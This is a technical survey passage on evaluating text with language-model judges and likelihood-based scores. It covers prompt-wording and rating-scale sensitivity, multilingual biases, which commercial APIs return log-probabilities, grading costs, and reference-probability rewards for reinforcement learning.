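| RealSumm | Coverage | 0.374 | 0.398 | |
| MQM | Accuracy | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.297 |
| MQM | Fluency | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
| MQM | Overall quality | 0.310 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| BAGEL | Informativeness | 0.391 | 0.406 | 0.403 |
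| BAGEL | Naturalness | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.332 |
| BAGEL | Fluency | 0.358 | 0.376 | 0.416 |
| SFRES | Informativeness | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| SFRES | Naturalness | 0.291 | 0.317 | 0.342 |
| SFRES | Fluency | 0.236 | 0.268 | 0.282 |

The instruction helped in 13 of the 14 rows, but never by more than about 0.03. Demonstrations helped in seven of nine rows, by up to 0.05, and both exceptions were for informativeness. A demonstration shows the model what this kind of text usually looks like, which probably helps with fluency and naturalness, but it can't show whether a new text includes all the facts in its own table.

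Demonstrations can raise correlations, as they did on BAGEL. Its texts use placeholders instead of names, as in "X is a cafe restaurant", and a model that has seen no examples is likely to assign the "X" a low probability. For the GPT-3 models, the correlation for naturalness rose from 0.217 without an instruction to 0.265 with one and 0.369 with demonstrations.

Some individual models changed more than the averages. On RealSumm, the instruction raised the correlation of text-curie-001, a smaller version of GPT-3, from 0.361 to 0.451, but lowered that of OPT-1.3B from 0.420 to 0.397. The samples are small, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. For translation accuracy, the benefit of adding demonstrations levelled off after four, and a single demonstration could make small models worse.

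These tests compare prompts with and without an instruction. They don't show how much the scores would change if a developer reworded "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary" without changing its meaning. Fu and colleagues left a wider study of prompts to future work.

### Rewording a rating prompt

Researchers have studied the wording of rating prompts much more thoroughly. In an early competition, the Eval4NLP 2023 shared task, teams prompted open models from a fixed list to grade translations and summaries, without further training. Noting that the teams tried only a few prompts, Leiter and Eger (2024, *PrExMe!*) combined three prompt structures, 24 task descriptions and ten output formats into 720 templates and ran them on seven open models.

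Many of the task descriptions differed mainly in tone. A neutral one began "Judge the quality of the following", and a sceptical one began "I'm not sure about this one". The output formats included several numerical ranges and sets of labels such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous".

Some models did better with labels and others with numbers, and these preferences carried over to new data. A prompt pattern's median performance was also a good predictor of how well it would work in other settings. But changing the requested range from "0 to 100" to "-1 to +1" could strongly affect how prompts and models ranked.

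Formatting failures may explain part of this. Of the answers to prompts without examples, 12.7% contained no usable score in the first phase and 22.3% in the second. Leiter and Eger gave the affected texts the average score for the template, which provides no information about their quality.

#### Separating wording from noise

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so a changed verdict after rewording doesn't prove that the wording caused it. *JudgeSense* names this as a main difficulty in measuring sensitivity to wording. Its benchmark has 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. The score measures only stability, so a judge that is wrong about every item still gets a perfect 1.0 if its verdicts are the same under both instructions.

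Repeating each judgement and taking the majority verdict can reduce the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* did this for ten questions, running each of two equivalent prompts 20 times per question. The two prompts produced the same majority verdict on eight questions with GPT-4o-mini and on seven with GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and close cases can flip by chance even with 20 trials.

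Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, with five judge models and 12 datasets. Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each original prompt, and human annotators rated how far pairs of prompts asked for the same evaluation. The average rating was 76 out of 100. In one pair, one prompt asks "Is the response understandable?" and the other asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend".

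The next table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which measures how often several raters choose the same category, corrected for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Raters | Prompt | Temperature | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The same each time | Near 0 | 0.89 |
| People | Five wordings | | 0.80 |
| Models | Five wordings | Near 0 | 0.40 |
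| Models | The same each time | 0.7 | 0.39 |

The 0.40 is the average in the results table in *Prompt Lottery*. The paper's text gives 0.24, perhaps because that figure also counts disagreement between different models. Either way, rewording the prompt changed the models' ratings far more than repeating it did, and about as much as raising the temperature to 0.7 with a fixed prompt. A developer who already averages several sampled ratings could therefore try a different wording for each sample without making extra calls.

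The models were most consistent when the evaluation question had a fairly definite answer. Kappa averaged 0.69 for whether an answer follows from the supplied evidence, 0.47 for whether it is correct, and 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue.

The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Fleiss' kappa treats a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as complete disagreement, which matters for the open-ended answers, where kappa was 0.28. Some paraphrases also change the standard slightly, since a reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Subasic and colleagues describe the human figures as normalized to run from 0 to 1, but an ordinary kappa can be negative, so the human and model figures may not be on the same scale.

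Correlations can hide this instability because individual ratings can change a lot without affecting average agreement with people. On three datasets, the correlation, apparently with human ratings, was at most 0.02 higher for the best of the five prompts than for the original prompt. The instability matters when a developer uses a single rating to accept or reject a text.

Subasic and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1 and concluded that more powerful models don't solve the problem. They based this on the agreement between the two models, which was poor on summaries (0.25) but good on objective tasks (0.82). Agreement between models doesn't show how sensitive GPT-5.1 is to wording.

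Combining several wordings made the ratings more stable. Using all five takes five times as much computation as using one. A selective version achieved 86% of the improvement with about twice the computation of a single prompt.

### The rating scale

A model that rates an answer 4 out of 5 may not rate it 80 out of 100, even though the two ratings look equivalent. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the numerical range in the prompt. They tested 13 ranges and converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded the answers.

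Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of the ratings on the other 12 scales differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's rating on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The table shows some of the scales for IFEval and for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. "Changed" is the share of ratings that differed from the 0–5 rating by more than 10 points.

| Scale | Arena-Hard, average | Arena-Hard, changed | IFEval, average | IFEval, changed |
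|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | | 83.2 | |
| 0 to 1 | 94.9 | 4.8% | 80.2 | 28.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 6.2% | 81.4 | 20.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 6.6% | 82.5 | 24.2% |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 5.0% | 82.0 | 21.4% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 23.4% | 77.2 | 32.2% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 28.8% | 77.6 | 36.4% |

Ordinary scales also gave different results, not just unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. On Arena-Hard, the average was 4.1 points lower on the 0–10 scale than on the 0–5 scale, although only 6.2% of the ratings moved by more than 10 points. Many small changes could produce this. For example, an answer that gets 5 out of 5 on one scale and 9 out of 10 on the other moves by exactly 10 points, so it isn't included in the 6.2%.

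Some of the changes are probably ordinary noise. The effect was larger on tasks that call for more judgement. When Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks of open-ended requests and writing, Arena-Hard and IFEval, 19.9% of ratings changed on them, compared with 11.8% for maths, science and programming.

#### Familiar numbers near the maximum

The largest changes came from scales whose maximum lies just above a number the model often gives. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 on this scale converts to (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8, or 80 points. On the 0–5 scale, the same model gave the maximum, which converts to 100 points, in 78.9% of cases.

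When the scale changed from 0–100 to 6.2–7.2, 81.5% of ratings changed by more than 10 points, compared with only 16.0% for the equally narrow 6–7 scale. An unusual maximum isn't always harmful. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often wrote 2.0, which is close to the maximum and converts to about 95 points out of 100.

#### Results for 17 judges

Kim and colleagues tested 17 judges on two of the scales, 0–5 and 0.74–1.48, using science and maths questions with known answers. The share of ratings that changed by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 13.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 22.7% for GPT-5-mini.

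Stronger judges were usually more stable, but size alone did not reliably predict stability. Llama 3.1 70B changed 94.0% of its ratings, almost as many as the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B changed more than Qwen3 8B (21.0% against 15.7%).

A change of rating scale matters if a developer has a fixed pass mark or compares averages from studies that used different scales. It doesn't matter much if the developer only wants to rank texts and all their scores move together.

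#### Stating when to give the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One listed every permitted score, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. The table shows the share of GPT-5-mini's ratings on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from its ratings on the 0–5 scale.

| Benchmark | Range only | List of scores | Maximum explained |
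|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME (maths) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Defining the maximum score worked best in maths, where "fully correct" has a clear meaning. On Arena-Hard, the judge still gave the maximum score to only 24.2% of the answers.

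The instruction brings ratings on other scales closer to those on the 0–5 scale, where GPT-5-mini very often gives the maximum. This doesn't prove that the ratings become more accurate, because the 0–5 ratings may themselves be too generous. A developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing an ordinary scale and keeping it.

### Log-probabilities in different languages

Developers can't directly compare a likelihood-based score for an English text with one for a Hindi text. A model that has seen much less Hindi than English in training will find Hindi harder to predict, however good the text is. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also tends to cut less common languages into more pieces. Here is one sentence in three languages, each version equally good, with invented numbers:

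| Language | Characters | Tokens | Total log-probability | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 8 | −16 | −2.00 | −0.40 |
| Hindi | 40 | 20 | −30 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| Chinese | 12 | 10 | −18 | −1.80 | −1.50 |

English has the best total, but Hindi has the best average per token. Many of the Hindi tokens are later pieces of words, which are easy to predict once the word has begun. Dividing by the number of characters removes the effect of the token count but puts Chinese last, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter. The three sentences are equally good, but their scores differ in all three columns.

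Comparing texts only within one language avoids the problem. Converting scores to ranks within each language doesn't make them comparable across languages, because ranks would hide a real difference in quality, such as a chatbot writing worse Hindi than English. To compare quality across two languages, a developer needs human ratings in both to find out what score a good text usually gets in each.

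*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured log-probabilities for answers with the same content in 23 languages. With Llama 3.1 8B, the total for Hebrew was 2.6 times as far from zero as the total for English, while the averages per token were almost the same. This pattern is expected, but the values aren't credible, because the averages are around −33 per token and a model that guessed uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 possible tokens would average about −11.8.

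#### The missing test of GPTScore

Fu and colleagues mainly considered English text. They suggested that a future version could use BLOOM, a multilingual model, to score text across languages.

Leiter and Eger included BARTScore for comparison, which gives some evidence about likelihood-based scoring in other languages. The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings on the Eval4NLP test data. Its second row shows the best results from prompting Platypus2-70B, their strongest model.

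| Evaluator | English–German | English–Spanish | English–Chinese | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.125 | 0.139 | −0.009 | 0.421 |
| Platypus2-70B, best prompt | 0.402 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.549 |

BARTScore did much worse on translations than on summaries. The evaluators were given the source but no reference, so BARTScore had to predict German, Spanish or Chinese text from an English sentence. If Leiter and Eger used one of the standard English versions of BART, it was unlikely to do this well. The comparison also favours Platypus2, which is a much larger model and whose row shows only the result from its best prompt.

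*xDial-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tested evaluators on dialogues in ten languages. For open models, the score was based on the probability that the model would answer "Yes", while ChatGPT wrote a rating from 1 to 5. Neither method used the probability of the dialogue itself.

They machine-translated English dialogues into nine languages and kept the human ratings of the English versions. The table shows average Pearson correlations for the relevance of single replies.

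| Evaluator | Score | English | German | Korean | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | written rating | 0.471 | 0.462 | 0.365 | 0.346 | 0.398 |
| Alpaca-7B | probability of "Yes" | 0.337 | 0.269 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Phoenix-7B | probability of "Yes" | 0.298 | 0.190 | 0.112 | 0.214 | 0.224 |

The training languages seem to matter more here than the scoring method. Alpaca builds on LLaMA, whose training text is mainly English, and its correlation fell by more than half in Hindi and Arabic. Phoenix builds on BLOOM and was further trained on instructions in several languages. It was weaker than Alpaca in English but stronger in Hindi and Arabic.

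None of these multilingual studies tested GPTScore with prompts in several languages, so its performance with such prompts is unknown and shouldn't be inferred from the English results.

### English instructions for texts in other languages

The language of the instructions and the language of the graded text can both affect a written rating. Several studies kept the instructions in English and changed only the language of the text.

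Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4's ratings with over 20,000 human judgements in nine languages, including English (eight according to the abstract). Three annotators judged each of about 7,300 texts, which came from a writing application that also ran on GPT-4.

In English, GPT-4 agreed almost perfectly with the annotators' majority, scoring a weighted F1 of 0.97 (1 is complete agreement). The annotators scored 0.98 among themselves. The gap between GPT-4 and the annotators was widest in Japanese, where GPT-4 scored 0.78 and the annotators 0.91. In Czech, GPT-4 scored 0.82 and the annotators 0.89.

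GPT-4 gave the top score to most texts. For Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, it almost never gave a lower score, even in the 26% of cases where the annotators disagreed. Most of the texts were good, so a judge that gave everything the top score would also have agreed with people most of the time. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the agreement comes from this.

They also shuffled 10% of the words in each text to see whether GPT-4 would rate the language as less natural. Its ratings for Chinese and Japanese hardly changed on two writing tasks. Flexible word order may be part of the reason, but a judge that overlooks scrambled text is of little use for grading fluency.

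Changing the prompt didn't solve these problems. More detailed instructions slightly lowered agreement with people, though they may also have made GPT-4 a little less generous. Adding examples with human ratings made no significant difference.

#### Consistency between languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five LLM judges gave the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They used five tasks covering 25 languages. Their abstract gives an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, but their results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

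These low kappa values exaggerate the disagreement between languages, because all the graded answers were reference answers and the right verdict was always "correct". On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers. With so few rejections, verdicts in two languages would match about 95.4% of the time by chance, so the kappa of 0.14 means they actually matched about 96% of the time.

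GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on a summarization task where it accepted only 65.6% of the reference summaries. The same calculation gives an actual agreement between languages of about 79%. GPT-4o therefore changed its verdict between languages more often than the judge with the lower kappa, although the tasks were different.

Within a task, the judges stayed closer to their verdicts on the English originals when the answers were in Spanish or German than when they were in languages with little training data, such as Telugu. Multilingual training didn't clearly help, since Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, was no more consistent than Qwen2.5. Fu and Liu recommend combining several judges.

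#### Agreement with human ratings by language

Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, measured agreement with human ratings for ten judges in seven languages. They used 500 texts per language, with the same content and the same human score in every language. The average Pearson correlations are calculated from the results for the ten judges:

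| Language | Average of ten judges | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Urdu | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Bengali | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Telugu | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The drop from English to Hindi was small for Gemini and larger for Llama. Some of it may come from translation quality, because each translation shares a human score with its original. If the translation is worse, a judge that correctly scores it lower will disagree with the human score.

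Adding a reference answer to the prompt usually reduced agreement. In English, the correlation fell by 0.38 for the judge glm-4-flash but rose by 0.04 for Qwen2.5-72B. Yamauchi and colleagues had found that references helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so developers should test whether a reference helps with their own judge and data.

### Instructions in other languages

Kim and colleagues varied the two languages separately in their study of rating scales. The table shows how often changing from the 0–5 scale to another moved GPT-5-mini's ratings by more than 10 points, averaged over 12 scales. Each comparison uses the same combination of languages.

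| Answer | Judge prompt | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% | 26.3% |
| English | Korean | 10.6% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| English | Chinese | 4.2% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 33.5% |
| English | Japanese | 2.1% | 15.3% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
| Korean | English | 1.8% | 13.0% | 9.3% | 29.9% |
| Korean | Korean | 4.1% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 39.0% |

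For English answers, writing the prompt in another language made the ratings less stable in all but two of twelve cases, Chinese and Japanese prompts on MATH-500. Changing the answers to Korean while keeping the prompt in English had no consistent effect, but changing the prompt to Korean as well made the ratings less stable on all four benchmarks. For this judge, the language of the prompt seems to matter more than the language of the answer.

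This supports the common practice of writing judge instructions in English, at least for GPT-5-mini, although the table measures only stability.

### Higher ratings for the same content

Zhou and colleagues found that judges rate the same content higher in some languages than in others. They used professional translations of requests and answers from RewardBench and also translated the judge's instructions. Because the instructions and the text being rated changed language together, the results can't show which one caused the difference.

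Four judges rated the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.51 in Greek and 3.44 in Hebrew (seventh overall), compared with 3.25 in English, 3.23 in French and 3.20 in Italian. The judges didn't all agree. M-Prometheus, which is trained specifically for multilingual judging, rated answers in the safety category lower in Hebrew (1.76) than in English (2.43).

Two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed a clearer pattern, generally giving higher ratings to languages with less text on the web. Hindi and Hebrew were among the three languages each judge rated highest, on both safety questions and difficult chat questions. The gap between the highest and lowest language averages was 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B.

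Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model rates text more leniently in a language where it is less certain what good writing looks like. Consistent with this, two of the judges gave higher average ratings in languages where their repeated judgements varied more. The study used the worse answer from each RewardBench pair, so a simpler possibility is that a judge weaker in Hindi misses more of the mistakes. Repeating the test with the better answers would help separate the two explanations, because missed mistakes should affect those ratings less.

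Languages less familiar to the model got higher ratings. This also seems inconsistent with likelihood bias, the tendency to overrate familiar text, though that bias may still affect comparisons between texts in the same language.

#### Pass marks and language

A judge can rank answers well in each language and still treat the languages unequally. Zhou and colleagues also tested four reward models. On safety questions, one of them, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, preferred the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with a single pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

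In one case, the request was a loaded question about why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepted the premise. That answer failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian with 3.57. Testing the model only on pairs wouldn't have revealed this difference, because the model scored the better answer higher in both languages.

On average across the tests, subtracting each language's average deviation from its scores reduced the largest gap in acceptance rates between languages from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. Some of the gap remained because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because translation changes some answers' scores more than others'.

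This correction also requires a program that identifies the language, and such programs can fail on text that mixes languages. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of these texts as English. With the English pass mark, the reward model accepted 75% of the mixed texts, compared with 50% of texts entirely in either language.

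## Access to log-probabilities and the cost of each method

Direct prompting only needs the model's written answer, so it works with any model. The verdict probability also needs the log-probability of a generated token, such as the "4" in a rating. GPTScore needs log-probabilities for text in the prompt, because the developer supplies the summary being graded. OpenAI's strongest models and all Claude models now return neither kind of log-probability.

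A developer can't easily compute a GPTScore from the log-probabilities of generated tokens. If the developer asks the model to repeat the summary, the probabilities reflect how easy the summary is to copy, and nearly all will be close to 1. The developer could instead supply the summary one token at a time and look up each next token in the service's list of likely continuations. A summary of 50 tokens would take 50 requests, and a list of 20 tokens would often leave out the unexpected words that affect the score most.

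### How OpenAI's models stopped supporting GPTScore

Fu and colleagues could run GPTScore on GPT-3 because OpenAI's Completions service returned prompt log-probabilities. OpenAI later said it had no plans to release new models through that service, and it withdrew text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024.

Later OpenAI models don't return prompt log-probabilities, so Wang and colleagues used davinci-002 in their software-engineering study. OpenAI describes it as a base model without instruction training (*davinci-002*). It may therefore ignore an instruction that names an aspect, though naming the aspect made little difference to GPTScore on other models.

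Even this fallback is probably gone. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002, and its list of upcoming shutdowns from later in the year no longer includes the model.

### Which models return log-probabilities for their answers

Hsiao lists which commercial models return log-probabilities for generated tokens and, in the last column, how many of the most probable tokens a developer can see at each position.

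| Model | Release | Log-probabilities | Most tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | no | |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | in some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | in some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | no | |
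| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | no | |
| All Claude models | | no | |

The verdict probability is less exact when only the five most probable tokens are listed. On a scale from 1 to 9, at least four ratings are always missing from the list. The error is usually small, because no missing rating can be more probable than the fifth token listed. It can be serious for a formula like Chen and colleagues', which gives a text a perfect score whenever "no" is missing from the list.

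The limit for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may also have changed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that both models returned an error when asked for the log-probabilities of two or more tokens per position. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20.

#### OpenAI's current models

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. They can do so in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI also says the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests without reasoning. A developer who wants verdict probabilities from a current OpenAI model therefore has to use one of the less capable ones. The two GPT models in Hsiao's table that show 20 tokens, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, shut down on January 14, 2027.

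Losing access to log-probabilities may matter less for reasoning models, because their long analyses probably leave little uncertainty in the verdict probabilities. Developers can instead average several ratings, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4, or ask the model to state its confidence.

The same rule affects direct prompting. Developers must also leave out the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so they can't use greedy decoding with these models or raise the temperature to get more varied ratings.

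#### Gemini and Claude

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that the feature worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the service began returning an error. Hsiao's "no" for these two models therefore seems to describe their status after the change, at least on Vertex AI.

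Another developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4.

Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists both log-probability settings as "Ignored". Most unsupported settings produce no error, so a program switched from GPT to Claude may receive an ordinary answer without the log-probabilities it needs. Having the program check for them would catch this problem.

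#### Possible reasons for the restrictions

None of this documentation explains the restrictions. OpenAI's error message for some models only states that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

Security research suggests that companies may restrict access to log-probabilities to keep details of their models private. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted a complete layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models through ordinary access to the service, for under $20. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, used the log-probabilities from a single request to identify the number format a model uses internally, and found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one.

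Companies may also restrict log-probabilities to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Log-probabilities would make distillation easier because they show the probability the model assigned to alternatives to each word. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that most large AI companies hide their models' reasoning, reportedly in part to prevent distillation. It is unknown whether they restricted log-probabilities for the same reason.

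### The cost of grading one text

A likelihood-based score takes a single pass through the model because every token of the article and the summary is already available, so the model can process them all together. With direct prompting, the model processes the prompt in the same way, then needs a further pass for each token of the rating it generates. These passes must run one after another because each token depends on the one before.

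Prices reflect this difference. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The next table applies these prices to a 1,000-token prompt, including the article and the summary, and to the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. It only illustrates relative costs, because GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer likelihood-based scoring or ratings without reasoning.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | One summary | 1,600 summaries |
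|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based score | 1,000 | 0 | $0.01 | $16 |
| Rating only | 1,000 | 5 | $0.01 | $16 |
| Rating with a short explanation | 1,000 | 200 | $0.02 | $32 |
| Rating after brief reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.06 | $96 |
| 20 sampled ratings | 20,000 | 400 | $0.22 | $352 |
| Rating after long reasoning | 1,000 | 10,000 | $0.51 | $816 |

A bare rating costs almost the same as a likelihood-based score, so cost is a good reason to choose likelihood-based scoring only if the alternative is repeated sampling or long reasoning. Sampling may be cheaper than the table suggests, since providers often charge less for input they have recently processed. Grading four aspects separately would multiply the cost in every row by four, including the first, because GPTScore uses a different prompt for each aspect.

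A model may use a few hundred reasoning tokens on an easy problem and tens of thousands on a hard one, and OpenAI charges for all of them as output. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. If the developer sets a lower limit and the model reaches it before it finishes reasoning, the developer pays for the tokens but gets no rating.

#### Fewer passes

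Some likelihood-based methods need more than one pass. FFLM compares five probabilities, which could be computed in two passes. A pass over the article followed by the summary gives the probability of the article alone and of the summary given the article. A pass over the summary, the article and the summary again gives the other three.

A prompted judge can use fewer calls by grading several texts at once. Wang and colleagues tested BatchEval, which puts ten responses in each prompt and repeats the grading five times with different groupings. GPT-4o therefore processed each response five times, compared with 20 for G-Eval. On code translation, BatchEval's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.737, slightly higher than with G-Eval or a single greedy rating. On the other two tasks, BatchEval did slightly worse than G-Eval.

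Choosing a smaller model can save more computation than choosing a different scoring method. Llama 3 70B needs roughly nine times as much computation per token as the 8B version, but in Murugadoss and colleagues' tests it was only slightly better, both with perplexity and with a full rubric.

### Open-weight evaluators

Developers can still use GPTScore with open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. A single pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the prompt, and no provider can withdraw the feature or change the model. Open-weight models therefore avoid one of the reasons Wang and colleagues give for calling likelihood-based methods impractical, which is that many commercial services hide the necessary probabilities.

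The software that runs the model may still need the right settings. TGI, Hugging Face's program for running models on a server, doesn't return prompt log-probabilities by default. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a developer has to turn on one option when starting the program and another in each request.

#### Before or after post-training

Many open-weight models come in a base version and a post-trained version. Direct prompting usually needs the post-trained version, because a base model may continue the prompt instead of answering it. Likelihood-based scoring works with either version, and there are arguments for using each.

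A base model learns to predict many kinds of text, so its probabilities may be less biased towards one style. Post-training teaches a model to write like a chat assistant, which could make other good writing less probable. But a post-trained model is more likely to take account of an instruction such as "Generate a coherent summary".

The little direct evidence suggests that it doesn't matter much whether the model is instruction-tuned. In Jia and colleagues' test of FFLM, instruction tuning barely changed the agreement with human ratings. That test covered only one small model and one aspect, so a developer should try models with and without instruction tuning on a sample of texts with human ratings. With a post-trained model, the summary should go where the assistant's answer would normally appear, because that is where the model has learned to write summaries.

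### The probability of a reference answer as a training reward

Researchers now also use likelihood-based scores to train models. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards the model if the answer is correct. This works well in maths, where a program can compare two numbers, but not for questions whose answers can take many forms. A prompted judge could check those answers, but it would have to grade every attempt and would sometimes accept wrong answers.

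*RLPR* (2025) removes the checker. After the model has written its reasoning, the program inserts the reference answer and measures how probable the model finds it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the reward as the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p\big(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t},\, z,\, x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the model's reasoning, and $y^*$ is the reference answer, which has $n$ tokens. Good reasoning should make the reference answer more probable.

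A central problem with GPTScore is that it compares different texts and so rewards common wording. Training that scores every attempt at a question by the log-probability of the same reference answer avoids this, because only the reasoning before the answer changes. Training also requires access to the model's weights, so the log-probabilities are always available.

#### Product or mean

VeriFree, a related method, uses the probability of the whole reference answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If a question has only one correct answer, this equals the average reward from a program that accepts only exact matches. For example, if the model would write the reference answer 30% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, the program's average reward is 0.3, which VeriFree computes directly.

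The mean of the token probabilities is less sensitive to a single improbable token than their product is. Suppose the tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The product is about 0.007, but the mean is 0.68. This is helpful if the model had the right answer and would just have chosen a different word, but less helpful if the improbable token is the number in "42 metres per second" and the model's reasoning led to a different number.

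*RLPR* reports that its reward works better than the plain likelihood. It also removes training examples whose rewards hardly vary across attempts, since these give little indication of which reasoning was better. Removing them makes training more stable.

#### Comparison with a model that checks answers

*Checking the Checkers* reports that the RLPR reward separated correct from incorrect responses to general questions, as labeled by humans, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.90. A model that checks answers scored 0.69, and a rule-based program scored 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

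Part of this gap may come from ties. If the checkers returned only pass or fail, many pairs would have tied, while probabilities almost never tie. A pass-or-fail checker that accepts 69% of correct responses and rejects 69% of incorrect ones has an ROC-AUC of 0.69. The figures also measure the quality of the reward, not the performance of a model trained on it.

#### Weaknesses

Scoring by the probability of the reference answer undervalues correct answers that are worded differently. If the reference answer is "the guard fell" and the reasoning leads to "the guard slipped over", the reward may be low although both are right. According to the review, VeriFree replaces the errors of a model that checks answers, which sometimes accepts wrong ones, with those of exact matching, which rejects right ones. Adding equivalent reference answers helped VeriFree only slightly. Razin and colleagues found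 a similar dependence on exact wording in reward models based on log-probabilities.

The method also needs a reference answer for every question, which rules out many open-ended requests. Published results are hard to compare because the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders to test the trained model.
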